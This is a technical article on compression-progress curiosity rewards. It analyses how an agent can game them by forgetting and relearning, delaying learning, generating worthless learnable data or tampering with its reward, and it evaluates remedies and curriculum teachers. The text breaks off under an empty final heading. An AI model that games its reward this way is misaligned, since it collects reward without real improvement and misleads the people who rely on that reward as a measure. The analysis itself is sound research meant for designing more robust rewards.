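# How an agent rewarded for compression progress can game the reward by forgetting, relearning or manufacturing learnable data

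## How an agent is paid for improving its own model

Compression progress is a proposed form of curiosity for artificial agents. The agent keeps a model of its world and earns a reward whenever that model becomes able to encode the agent's past observations in fewer bits. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on the idea since 1990, first with small neural networks and later as a general theory that he extends to science, art, music and jokes. It is a kind of intrinsic motivation, in which an agent generates its own rewards. External rewards, such as points in a game or a penalty for bumping into a wall, come from the environment and are often rare. A robot in a maze may wander for a long time before it reaches the exit, and curiosity gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

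Rewarding compression progress is appealing partly because the reward looks hard to fake. If an agent earns reward only when its model improves, maximizing the reward should give it a better model. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, call this a "folk claim" and prove a version of it under strict conditions on how the designer measures progress. Outside those conditions, an agent can collect the reward without learning anything. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure drifts away from its target once someone optimizes it.

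### The compressor and the controller

The agent has two learning parts. The compressor, or model, predicts the agent's data, which lets it encode them in fewer bits. The controller chooses actions to maximize the sum of future rewards. It learns by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error and makes an action more likely when reward follows it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) specifies only the goal, a shorter description of the data, and leaves the controller to learn which actions achieve it.

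In his scheme, the controller and the compressor run in parallel. At each time step the controller reads the history (everything the agent has observed and done so far, including rewards), takes an action and receives the next observation. It then checks whether a curiosity reward has arrived from the compressor, counts zero if none has, and updates its behavior. Meanwhile, the compressor's loop takes a snapshot of the history, measures how many bits the current compressor needs to encode it, and runs a learning algorithm on it to produce a new compressor. The loop then measures how many bits the new compressor needs for the same snapshot and sends the controller a reward based on the two numbers. This may take many time steps, so the reward can arrive long after the actions that earned it, and the controller has to work out which actions those were.

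Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives a toy example with red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that the compressor can easily learn, and every blue box holds a generator of white noise. The controller needs to learn only one policy, which is to open the next unopened red box. A red box stops producing reward once the compressor has learned its pattern.

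In the simplest version, the controller affects the compressor only through the data it gathers. The 2010 paper also allows actions that start the compressor's learning algorithm, so the controller can learn when to learn and what to learn. This is useful because learning takes time, but it also gives the controller, which maximizes reward, some control over the process that produces the reward.

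### Prediction and compression as one task

A compressor that gives each possible next observation a probability can convert those probabilities into codes. An event with probability q gets a code of about −log₂ q bits, so likely events get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. For example, a lamp flashes red 400 times, green 200 times, and blue and yellow 100 times each. Before learning anything about the lamp, a compressor gives each color a probability of 1/4 and uses 2 bits per flash, or 1,600 bits in all. After some learning, it gives red a probability of 1/2, green 1/4, and blue and yellow 1/8 each. Red now takes 1 bit, green 2, and blue and yellow 3 each, so the same history takes 400 + 400 + 300 + 300 = 1,400 bits. Better prediction shortens the encoding because the probabilities determine the number of bits. The number of bits a compressor needs to encode a set of data is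 its code length for those data.

A full account also charges for the compressor itself. Anyone who wants to decode the 1,400 bits needs the new probabilities too, and if these take 20 bits to write down, the true saving is 180 bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, count both parts in compression progress. They contrast it with learning progress, the wider notion of improvement over time in any measure of error or skill, which leaves the size of the model out. The charge has a purpose. A compressor could copy the whole history into its own memory and then "predict" every flash without error, and if nobody counted the copy, this would look like perfect understanding. (Setting the 20 bits aside keeps the arithmetic simple from here on.)

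### The reward formula

*Driven by Compression Progress* puts this into symbols. For a compressor p and a history h, C(p, h) measures how well p compresses h. The basic choice is

C(p, h) = l(p)

where l(p) is the length in bits of a program p that reproduces h exactly. Such a program has to contain a correction for every wrong prediction, which is why Schmidhuber in 2010 describes the same quantity as the bits for the predictor plus the bits for the data's deviations from it. Fewer bits mean a better model. The reward for passing from an old compressor to a new one is

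r = f[C(p_old, h), C(p_new, h)]

where f turns the two numbers into one. Schmidhuber calls f(a, b) = a − b the "most obvious" choice. For the lamp it gives 1,600 − 1,400 = 200, the number of bits saved.

A variant of the measure takes running time into account:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log τ(p, h)

Here τ is the time that p needs to compute h. With logarithms to base 2, halving the running time improves the score as much as saving one bit. A compressor of 1,400 bits that runs in 1,024 steps scores 1,410, and one of the same length that does the same job in 512 steps scores 1,409. Under this variant, an agent can get some reward for predicting faster, even if it predicts no better. Faster prediction is useful to an agent with limited computing power, and the logarithm keeps the reward for it small.

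Schmidhuber's formula comes with a rule that the designer has to test the old compressor and its successor on "the same data, namely, the history so far." Without this rule, an unchanged compressor could appear to improve. The compressor that has learned the lamp's pattern needs 1,400 bits for the 800 mixed flashes but only 800 bits for 800 flashes from a lamp stuck on red, so comparing those two figures would show 600 bits of progress. Using different data could also hide real progress. If the history has grown to 1,000 flashes with the same mix of colors, the improved compressor needs 1,750 bits for it, which would look like a loss compared with the old compressor's 1,600 bits for 800 flashes.

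In Schmidhuber's step-by-step version of the formula, h includes the newest observation. The old compressor makes its prediction before the observation arrives, the new compressor has already learned from it, and the reward measures the improvement from one to the other. The new compressor is therefore tested on data it has learned from, which is another reason to penalize memorized data.

The rule needs a full record, so the first principle in Schmidhuber's 2008 paper is "Store everything," when storage allows. The agent keeps the raw history of actions, observations and rewards, and the compressor works in a separate and typically smaller part of the storage. Schmidhuber argues that storage for a lifetime of video will soon be cheap. Computing time is the harder constraint, because testing a compressor on the whole history takes longer as the history grows. He reports that practical implementations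 up to 2010 had used only parts of it. The rule also does not control which data the agent collects. Both compressors are tested on the same history, but the agent's own actions helped determine what is in it.

### What happens when the model gets worse

Schmidhuber requires only that f map pairs of real numbers to real numbers, which leaves open what reward the agent gets when its compressor deteriorates, say when the lamp's code length climbs back from 1,400 to 1,600 bits. Signed progress, a − b, gives −200, so the agent loses the reward it gained earlier. Clipped progress, max(0, a − b), gives zero, so the agent keeps that reward. Absolute learning progress, |a − b|, gives +200, so the agent is rewarded for the deterioration. The informal passages of the 2008 paper describe a reward "whenever" the compressor learns to save bits, in proportion to the bits saved. A programmer could implement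 that description with or without a penalty for losses.

The ambiguity is as old as the idea of rewarding improvement. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes two versions. In one, the controller maximizes the sum of future "positive or negative changes" in the reliability of the model's predictions, so losses reduce the reward. In the other, an extra network learns to predict how far each training step will shift the model's output, and the reward is the absolute size of that predicted shift. A shift toward a worse prediction is therefore rewarded as much as an equal shift toward a better one. Mittal and Gupta remove the choice by including the negative sign in their definition. All three versions give the same reward as long as the compressor only improves. Once it has setbacks, the choice of f determines whether gains and losses cancel over a lifetime.

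### The noisy TV

The earliest version of artificial curiosity, from 1990, rewarded the controller in proportion to the model's prediction errors rather than its progress, on the assumption that a model with large errors has much to learn. By 1991 Schmidhuber had recognized that this reward never runs out where part of the environment is inherently unpredictable, because the errors there never go away. The standard illustration is the noisy TV, a source of pure randomness that agents rewarded for prediction error keep watching. If the lamp picked among its four colors at random with equal chances, no compressor could average fewer than 2 bits per flash, so an agent rewarded by the size of its error would receive 2 bits at every flash for as long as it watched.

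Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the problem as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which no amount of data removes. Prediction error combines the two. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the same problem can arise without true randomness, when the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too weak for the task or the agent sees only part of the environment. They also built the noisy-TV thought experiment, putting a TV in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel.

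An agent rewarded for improving its model has no lasting incentive to seek out darkness or noise. In the dark, it soon predicts its unchanging input perfectly and has no bits left to save. In front of white noise, it has many bits to encode but cannot compress them. As Schmidhuber writes in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019), "Both the totally predictable and the fundamentally unpredictable will get boring." Noise can still produce a small reward at first. If a lamp flashes four colors at random with equal probability, a compressor that expects red half the time uses an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits per flash. It can save a quarter of a bit per flash by learning that the colors are equally likely. It has then reached the entropy of the source, the smallest average number of bits that any compressor can achieve, and the reward stops.

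Experiments support this, though their results are less clear-cut than the theory. In the 1991 paper, a curious agent moved among 100 states, some with predictable reactions and some with random ones. Its errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Hou and colleagues tested a progress reward on images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps.

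*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests an agent that walks a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. When the reward was prediction error, the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps was 7.114, no better than guessing one half for every pixel, which would score about 7.07. When the reward was one-step progress, meaning the drop in error on a single observation after a single training step, the error was 2.939. Random walking did better than either, at 2.348. It does well on an open grid because it soon drifts into the learnable half, but the result still weakens the case for simple progress measures.

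Bhaskara and Wang blame the noise in a score taken from one observation. Another, more systematic cause is that a training step on a frame of static shifts the prediction toward that frame, so the error on that frame drops a little, although the next frame will be just as hard to predict. Most of that apparent gain would disappear if the model were scored on the whole history, as Schmidhuber's rule requires. When Bhaskara and Wang replaced the one-step comparison with a learned estimate of the error that would remain after training, the final error fell to 1.858.

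Mittal and Gupta measured progress on a fixed set of test data and let a scheduler choose among 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and eight families of noise. The scheduler used 50.4% of its samples on noise when rewarded for prediction error and 21.9% when rewarded for signed progress. Uniform random choice would have put 25% there, so the progress reward kept the scheduler from favoring noise but was only slightly better than chance at avoiding it.

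### Two meanings of gaming

Avoiding noise does not make the reward safe to maximize, because an agent can still game compression progress in two senses. A safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

The agent may collect *reward without improvement*, meaning that its total reward exceeds what its compressor has gained. This happened when the unchanged lamp compressor seemed to save 600 bits because the test data had become easier. The fault lies in how the reward is calculated. Mittal and Gupta measure this excess as the total reward minus the true reduction in the model's error on a fixed test, and a designer can try to keep it at or near zero.

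The agent may also collect *reward for real improvement on worthless data*. Suppose it builds a new lamp every morning, gives each one a different pattern of colors, and learns every pattern by noon. The compressor then needs fewer bits for the history than it did that morning, so the reward reflects real improvement. But nobody needed those patterns, and the agent itself has no use for them except to earn reward. Better accounting cannot detect this, because C(p, h) counts bits regardless of what they describe. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since it does not certify that the test data cover everything the people who deploy the agent care about.

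Schmidhuber's theory assumes that compressing the history is good. He argues that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent. The assumption is plausible for data from the world in which the agent has to act, but weaker for data the agent has produced in order to learn it. The theory treats producing such data as normal. Schmidhuber says an agent can have fun by compressing known data better, or by acting to generate more data and then learning to compress it, as he thinks painters and composers do. An agent that spends its time on puzzles it made itself, or works on encrypted strings and then reveals the key to itself, is following the same rule.

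The known ways for an agent to get unearned or worthless reward exploit different parts of the design. The agent can let its compressor get worse and then relearn what it lost. It can change what the score measures by choosing easy data for the test or by overfitting a test set that the designer uses too often. It can look for or manufacture an endless supply of learnable patterns. It can also tamper with its observations, its stored history or the program that computes the reward.

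## Forgetting and relearning: when the cycle pays

A model that forgets something and then relearns it ends up no better than before. The agent may still earn a net reward from this cycle, depending on how the reward counts the loss from forgetting and whether new data arrive before the model recovers.

### Fixed data

Suppose the history h stays the same while the compressor passes through a series of versions, from p₀ to p_T. Signed progress gives a reward of C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h) for the first change, C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h) for the next, and so on. In the sum, every code length between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these cancel:

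total signed progress = C(p₀, h) − C(p_T, h)

Such a sum telescopes, so the total depends only on the compressor's starting and ending states. The total has an upper limit because no code length can fall below zero.

The lamp compressor needs 1,400 bits for its 800 flashes in its good state and 1,600 in its bad state. Under signed progress, forgetting costs 200 bits of reward and relearning returns them, so the agent has earned nothing after one lap or after a hundred. Clipped progress gives zero for the first half of the lap and 200 bits for the second. After ten laps the agent has collected 2,000 bits, although the history never took more than 1,600 bits to encode and the compressor is back where it started. (Absolute learning progress would pay 400 bits per lap.) In general,

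total clipped progress = total signed progress + the sum of all losses along the way

so clipping overstates the improvement by exactly the amount the compressor forgot.

Mittal and Gupta prove that clipped reward grows in proportion to the number of laps in a two-state cycle like this one. They also ran such a cycle, using the grid puzzles and noise from their scheduler experiment, with 512 fixed test examples per family. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, total clipped reward averaged 1.417 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while total signed progress averaged −0.072 nats, meaning the model had become slightly worse. The average gap of 1.490 nats is the sum of the losses that clipping left out. Mittal and Gupta wrote the cycle into the experiment themselves, so the result confirms the arithmetic but does not show that an agent would discover the cycle on its own.

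Bhaskara and Wang clip negative rewards to zero in their grid experiment, both for one-step progress and for their own improved reward. They reason that the error on an observation cannot, on average, fall below the level that would remain after training, so a negative value must come from noise in the estimate. This argument is fair for their own reward, which compares the current error with an estimate of that level, but weaker for one-step progress, where a negative value can also mean that the training step made the prediction worse.

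*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines two exploration bonuses. One of them, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving to a more novel state and doesn't penalize it for moving back. Alone, this rule would have a similar weakness, because an agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth across the same boundary. NovelD prevents this by rewarding only the first visit to a state in each episode.

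The cancellation of signed rewards is related to a general result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. They showed that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) never changes which behavior is best. Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, the potential Φ gives each state a number, and the discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts. Signed progress on fixed data has this form when γ = 1 and Φ is minus the code length. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests treating curiosity the same way, with prediction error as the potential. The agent would gain reward when it turned toward a noisy TV, because its error would rise, and lose reward when it looked away, so it could not keep accumulating reward by turning back and forth.

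### A growing history

In Schmidhuber's theory the history grows with every observation, and both compressors have to encode the latest version of it. Write h₀ for the history at the start and h_t for the history after t new items. When item t arrives, the agent is still using the compressor p_{t−1}, and the item adds some bits to the encoding. Call this number the item's arrival cost, a_t:

C(p_{t−1}, h_t) = C(p_{t−1}, h_{t−1}) + a_t

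The compressor then changes to p_t, and the agent receives

r_t = C(p_{t−1}, h_t) − C(p_t, h_t) = C(p_{t−1}, h_{t−1}) + a_t − C(p_t, h_t)

Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate code lengths as before, but the arrival costs remain:

lifetime reward = C(p₀, h₀) + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) − C(p_T, h_T)

The agent's lifetime reward therefore equals the starting code length, plus the bits needed to encode each new item when it arrived, minus the final code length of everything.

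Bhaskara and Wang published the same identity for prediction errors, starting from an empty history. In their version, each observation contributes its error on arrival minus its error at the end of training. They wanted to avoid checking the model against the whole history at every step, which takes computing time that grows with the square of the number of steps.

The identity gives another reason why noise brings no lasting reward, since a random item takes about as many bits to encode at the end as it did on arrival. It also means that an item the compressor predicts well on arrival adds almost no reward. A compressor that generalizes well encodes new data in few bits from the start, which leaves the agent less reward to collect. Over a lifetime, the agent collects the most reward if its compressor is bad whenever data arrive and good at the end.

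Forgetting before new data arrive can therefore pay, even when the reward subtracts every loss. Suppose the agent has 100 items, which cost 2 bits each under its good model and 8 bits each under a bad one. It forgets, waits while 50 more items of the same kind arrive, and relearns:

| Event | Items in the history | Code length in bits | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgets | 100 | rises from 200 to 800 | −600 |
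| New items arrive | 150 | rises from 800 to 1,200 | 0 |
| The model relearns | 150 | falls from 1,200 to 300 | +900 |

The agent has gained 300 bits of reward. Had it kept the good model, the 50 new items would have taken 2 bits each on arrival, the history would also have ended at 300 bits, and the agent would have received no reward. Both comparisons in the table follow Schmidhuber's same-data rule. The gain comes from the 50 new items, which arrived after the agent forgot and so add to the reward for relearning but not to the penalty for forgetting. It equals the number of new items times the difference in bits per item between the two models, here 50 × 6, however many old items there are. The agent can repeat the cycle for as long as new items keep coming. With clipped progress, forgetting would carry no penalty and the agent would keep the full 900 bits.

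The gap can be even larger when the model starts out wrong rather than ignorant. A model that gives each color of a four-color lamp an equal probability needs 2 bits per flash, but one that gives red a probability of 1/1,024 needs 10 bits for every red flash. An agent could therefore earn more reward by correcting a confidently wrong model than by retraining one that has only forgotten. Mittal and Gupta treat every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which limits the loss on any prediction to about 6.6 bits.

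All this follows from the definition, not from experiments. Bhaskara and Wang do not draw this conclusion from their identity. They argue for scoring the whole history partly because rewards based only on the current observation can let a model get worse at what it learned earlier. Scoring the whole history does subtract such a loss when it happens. But their identity implies that the agent gets the full amount back if the model recovers before the end, plus extra reward for the data that arrived in between.

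### Discounting and delay

Reinforcement learning agents usually discount the future. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. On fixed data, discounting makes the signed forget-and-relearn cycle a net loss, because the agent loses 200 bits of reward now and regains 200 bits later, when they count for less.

When the data grows, whether the cycle yields a net gain depends on the discount factor γ. If one item arrives per step, relearning comes 50 steps after forgetting, so the agent gives up 600 bits for a later reward worth 900γ^50. The cycle breaks even when γ^50 = 2/3, or γ ≈ 0.992. It loses about 55 bits at γ = 0.99, gains about 100 at γ = 0.995, and gains about 256 at γ = 0.999.

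Bhaskara and Wang's discounted version of the identity helps explain these numbers. It contains an extra term that subtracts, at every step, a fraction 1/γ − 1 of the model's current error on all earlier data. At γ = 0.99 this fraction is about 1%. Forgetting adds 600 bits to the code length of the old items, which reduces the agent's reward by about 6.06 bits per step, while each new item adds only 6 extra bits of reward. The agent therefore loses from the start, and the extra code length grows with every new item.

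With one new item per step, then, forgetting can increase the agent's total discounted reward only if it affects fewer than about 1/(1 − γ) old items. This limit is about 100 items at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An agent with a long history would lose reward by forgetting everything, but it could still gain reward by forgetting a pattern that it has seen only a few times and can soon start seeing often.

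Discounting is therefore a partial safeguard, but Bhaskara and Wang remove it by letting γ approach 1, because they care about the model's accuracy at the end of training. The interest term then disappears. Schmidhuber's agent likewise maximizes the undiscounted sum of its rewards over the rest of its life.

An agent can gain the same extra reward without forgetting anything, by postponing learning. Suppose it has not yet learned the pattern in its 100 items. If it learns the pattern now, it earns 600 bits of reward, and the next 50 items bring no more. If it waits until those 50 items have arrived, it earns 900 bits, which is 300 more. The break-even discount factor is the same as before, because the agent is again giving up 600 bits now for 900 later.

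If an agent can learn a new pattern in one go and one item arrives per step, it maximizes its discounted reward by waiting about 1/(1 − γ) steps before learning, where γ is the discount factor. An agent without a discount would wait until just before the end of its life. Schmidhuber's 2010 version of the theory makes this delay possible because it lets the controller decide when the compressor learns. External rewards discourage this delay, because an agent that postpones learning has to act on a bad model in the meantime.

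### Causing forgetting through the choice of data

An agent can make its model forget by choosing what the model trains on, even without access to the model's internals. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so training on new data can overwrite older knowledge. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting so as to distinguish it from a justified change of belief. They imagine training a learner on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions change on average, it has lost information. They found forgetting by this measure in every kind of deep learning they tested: regression, classification, generative modeling (learning to produce data like the training data) and reinforcement learning. Forgetting occurred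 even when the source of the data never changed, and it rose sharply when they switched a small network to new classes of data.

A controller can cause a similar switch by moving somewhere else. Sanati and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the agent's behavior determines its future observations, so the data keep shifting as the agent learns. For example, an agent that has learned the flash pattern of a lamp in one room could spend a long time in a second room, training its compressor on a different lamp until the compressor forgot the first pattern. It could then go back, collect many new flashes while the compressor still predicted them badly, and let the compressor relearn the pattern.

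The agent would usually gain less than in the worked example, because a network that trains on every observation starts to recover as soon as the agent returns. If the code length per item fell steadily from 8 bits to 2 over the 50 new items, the items would average 5 bits on arrival, and the agent would gain 150 bits instead of 300. A reward based only on the current observation would be easier to exploit, since it would not include the loss in the first room while the agent was in the second.

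Not every learner can exploit this cycle. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners, which update a full probability distribution over possible models, do not forget by their definition, even if none of those models is correct. But the approximations that make Bayesian learning practical can forget. In their linear regression example, changing the order of the same four observations changed the final predictions of a simplified Bayesian learner and an ordinary gradient-trained one, but not those of the exact learner.

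### Evidence from curiosity rewards

*Coherence Progress*, a paper on measuring how interesting an observation is, notes that an observer who forgets a pattern may find an old observation interesting again. Experiments have found the corresponding effect in artificial agents, though those agents were rewarded for prediction error instead of progress.

*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The prediction error is the reward, on the assumption that it is high for unfamiliar observations and falls with repeated visits. The researchers trained an agent on the Atari game *James Bond*, where every episode opens with the same frame. The reward for that frame should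 have fallen toward zero, but it rose during training.

Hwang and colleagues also compared rewards for the moments just before the agent died. These were lower after 60 million frames of training than after 20 million, but had risen again by 100 million. They suggest that by then the agent was more often reaching the ocean, where the background and enemies are different, and that the network forgot the earlier scenes.

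To isolate the cause, the researchers built a grid of 100 squares, each with its own fixed random pattern, and had an agent move through it at random. The agent started in the center and could return there only by being reset. When they never reset it, the network's error on the starting pattern rose. When they reset it every 200 steps, the error kept falling. When they made each episode ten steps longer than the last, the error rose again, because the network trained on more and more other squares between visits to the start. Since the agent moved at random in all three cases, the amount of other data between visits was enough to determine whether the reward fell or rose.

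The researchers also tested a reward based on visit counts, which let them set the rate of forgetting directly. An agent in a six-room maze reached an average score of about 0.6 with exact counts. When the counts shrank by 0.1% at every iteration, it scored almost zero.

In FARCuriosity, the proposed remedy, the agent stores its current curiosity module and starts a new one when the prediction error jumps to more than ten times its recent average. It reloads a stored module when it returns to a similar scene. The reward for the opening frame of *James Bond* then stayed almost level after a short initial rise, and the agent's average score was 13,073, compared with 2,946 for ordinary RND. FARCuriosity beat RND in eight of 16 Atari games, mainly those with varied scenery, but scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where RND scored 210.

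These results show that a curiosity reward can recover after a network forgets, which the cycle requires, but they do not show an agent exploiting the cycle. The forgetting was a side effect of training. An agent rewarded for error also receives its reward as soon as the error is high, whereas an agent rewarded for progress receives it only when the error falls again. Later experiments by Sanati and colleagues add evidence that forgetting is common but do not measure curiosity rewards.

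No published experiment appears to show an agent deliberately forgetting in order to earn curiosity reward. This is only weak evidence that agents would not do it, because neither Hwang and colleagues nor Mittal and Gupta set out to test whether an agent would learn to do this.

### Testing the remedies

Subtracting losses removes the gain on fixed data but leaves the agent 300 bits in the case of the 100 items. A designer could also subtract the bits that new data adds on arrival, by comparing the old compressor's code length for the old history with the new compressor's code length for the new one. The sum would telescope again, to C(p₀, h₀) − C(p_T, h_T), and forgetting would gain nothing. But the agent would then lose reward for almost everything it observed. It would lose 100 bits by seeing the 50 new items, even with a good model, and could avoid that loss by sitting in the dark, where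 new observations take hardly any bits to encode.

A better remedy is to save a copy of the best compressor so far and reward the agent only when a new one compresses the current history better. The designer also has to run the saved copy on the new items, because comparing against its old score would break the same-data rule. In the worked example, the saved compressor encodes all 150 items in 300 bits. The relearned compressor also needs 300, so the agent gets no reward for forgetting and relearning.

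Keeping one saved copy of the compressor may not prevent reward for relearning if the compressor is too small to learn everything at once. Suppose it can specialize in items of kind A or kind B, encoding those in 2 bits each and items of the other kind in 8. An agent starts with 100 A items and a compressor specialized in A, then collects 150 B items and retrains on B. The code length falls from 1,400 to 1,100 bits, the agent earns 300, and the B specialist becomes the saved copy. The agent then collects 100 more A items and retrains on A. The code length falls from 1,900 to 1,600 bits, and the agent earns another 300 for a compressor it had before.

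The designer can prevent this by keeping both specialists and comparing each new compressor with whichever saved copy does best on the current history. This takes more storage and computing time, since every saved copy has to encode the new data. If storage is limited, an agent could again earn reward by relearning whatever was deleted. FARCuriosity, for instance, keeps at most 800 modules and replaces the least recently used one when full, so a progress reward that used such a store as its baseline could be gamed this way.

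Replay mixes stored observations into later training to prevent forgetting. Schmidhuber's agent already keeps its full history, so it has the data for this. If practice keeps each of the 100 old items compressed to 2 bits, the cycle cannot begin. Sanati and colleagues note that replay takes more memory and computing time as the store grows and the learner draws on it more often. Replay also doesn't remove the incentive to forget, so an agent that controls its compressor's training could skip the old data. PowerPlay, a later scheme of Schmidhuber's, accepts a new version of a problem solver only if it solves a new problem and can still solve all the earlier ones.

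Of these measures, only subtracting arrival costs stops an agent from postponing learning. If the compressor has never learned a pattern, there is no better copy to compare it with and no old skill to protect. Scoring progress on fixed test data removes the gain from waiting, because the total reward then depends only on the first and last compressor, and a discount makes early learning earn more reward than late learning.

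A strict ban on getting worse would also rule out the kinds of forgetting that help a network learn. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) studied training methods that repeatedly damage part of a network and then retrain it. In one test, 10% of the training images had random labels. Disturbing the network's weights reduced its accuracy more on those images than on correctly labeled ones, so the damage fell mainly on what the network had memorized. Resetting the later layers between rounds of training improved accuracy on several small image datasets, compared with training for the same total time without resets. It also helped on the larger Tiny-ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Sanati and colleagues likewise found that networks in their regression tests trained fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting.

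Signed progress allows such a detour if the agent does not discount. If a compressor loses 600 bits on unchanged data and then regains 650, its agent receives a net reward of 50. But if the recovery takes 50 steps and γ = 0.99, the 650 bits are worth only about 393 at the start, so the agent gets more reward by avoiding the useful reset. Comparing the compressor with a saved copy handles this case better, because the agent is rewarded for the 50 bits of real improvement and not penalized for the temporary loss.

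## Teaching systems that reward forgetting on purpose

The remedies so far either penalize forgetting or withhold reward for relearning. Automatic curricula, by contrast, have often rewarded forgetting. In an automatic curriculum, a learner trains on many tasks, and a teacher program picks the next task. The teacher scores each task by how much the learner's performance on it has recently changed and favors those with high scores. In many of these systems the score is absolute learning progress, so drops in performance count as much as gains.

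A teacher that counted only improvement would neglect a task the learner was forgetting, and without practice the learner would keep forgetting it. When the score is the absolute value of the change in performance, the teacher returns to that task. Once the learner has recovered, its performance levels off, the score drops toward zero and the teacher moves on.

### How the score developed

An early version comes from robotics. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, described SAGG-RIAC, a program with which a robot sets its own practice goals, such as points for its hand to reach. The robot's competence at a goal is typically minus the squared distance by which it missed, so zero is a perfect score. The program divides the space of goals into regions and scores each region on the last ζ goals the robot tried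 there:

interest = |total competence in the older half − total competence in the newer half| / ζ

Suppose ζ is 20, and competence averaged −0.5 over the older ten attempts and −0.2 over the newer ten. The totals are −5 and −2, so the interest is 3/20 = 0.15. If the robot had got worse by the same amount, the interest would also be 0.15. Baranes and Oudeyer justify treating losses like gains with the example of a robot that breaks a body part and loses competence in a region it had mastered. They argue that it should return there, at least to check whether it can recover.

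In 70% of cases, the robot picks a random goal from a region chosen according to interest. In 20% it picks a goal from anywhere, and in 10% it retries something close to its worst attempt in an interesting region. When a region has collected enough attempts, the program splits it in two, choosing a split that separates high interest from low.

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, applied the same idea to neural networks learning a fixed list of tasks. Their simplest algorithm trains the learner on task i, observes its score x, and compares this with the score from the last time the learner trained on that task:

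r = x(now) − x(last time)

It then updates a running average for the task, Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q, where α sets the weight of the newest change, r. It usually picks the task with the largest |Q| but sometimes picks one at random. Two variants replace r with the slope of a line fitted through several scores. A fourth algorithm draws one recent change at random from each task's record and picks the task whose drawn change has the largest absolute value.

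In Matiisen and colleagues' test on adding nine-digit numbers, versions that used the absolute value learned faster than the best hand-designed curriculum. The absolute value helped almost all the algorithms, though they ran each only three times.

These methods need a list of tasks or a division into regions. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, taught simulated walkers to cross obstacle courses that varied continuously, for instance in the height and spacing of stumps. Their algorithm, ALP-GMM, finds the most similar course the learner has tried before and computes

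absolute learning progress = |new reward − old reward|

The teaching system fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the last 250 courses and their progress values. It picks 20% of courses at random. For the rest, it picks a cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's average progress and draws the next course from it.

After 20 million training steps, walkers taught by ALP-GMM, which counts declines in score as well as gains, had mastered 39.6% of the test courses. The figure was 33.3% for Covar-GMM, a similar method that ignores declines, and 18.2% for walkers trained on random courses. Each figure is an average over 32 runs. In a simplified simulation where practice could only raise the learner's score, Covar-GMM usually did better. These results fit the idea that counting declines helps by detecting forgetting, but the two methods also use different lengths of training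 history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

CURIOUS, an algorithm for a simulated robot arm, sorts goals into modules such as reaching, pushing a cube and stacking cubes. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, had the agent spend 10% of its episodes testing itself. Its competence C at a module is the share of successes in the last l tests, and its learning progress LP is C now minus C as it stood l tests earlier. It then chooses module i out of N with probability

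p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP of i| / (sum of |LP| over all modules)

where ε is the share of random choices. If ε is 0.2 and there are four modules, of which one has improved by 0.3, one has declined by 0.3 and two have not changed, the first two each get 45% of the choices and the others 5% each. The same probabilities decide which module the agent learns about when it trains on stored experience.

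Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, scaled this up to the video game Minecraft, where the agent had to obtain any of 107 items on request. For each item they kept a fast running average of the success rate, p_fast, and smoothed it again to get a slower one, p_slow. They passed both through a function that magnifies changes at low success rates:

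f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

With f applied, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The bidirectional measure is |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, and the unidirectional measure is the same difference, clipped instead of made absolute. Under both measures, about 90% of training goes to roughly the fifth of the items with the highest scores.

### Recovery from forgetting

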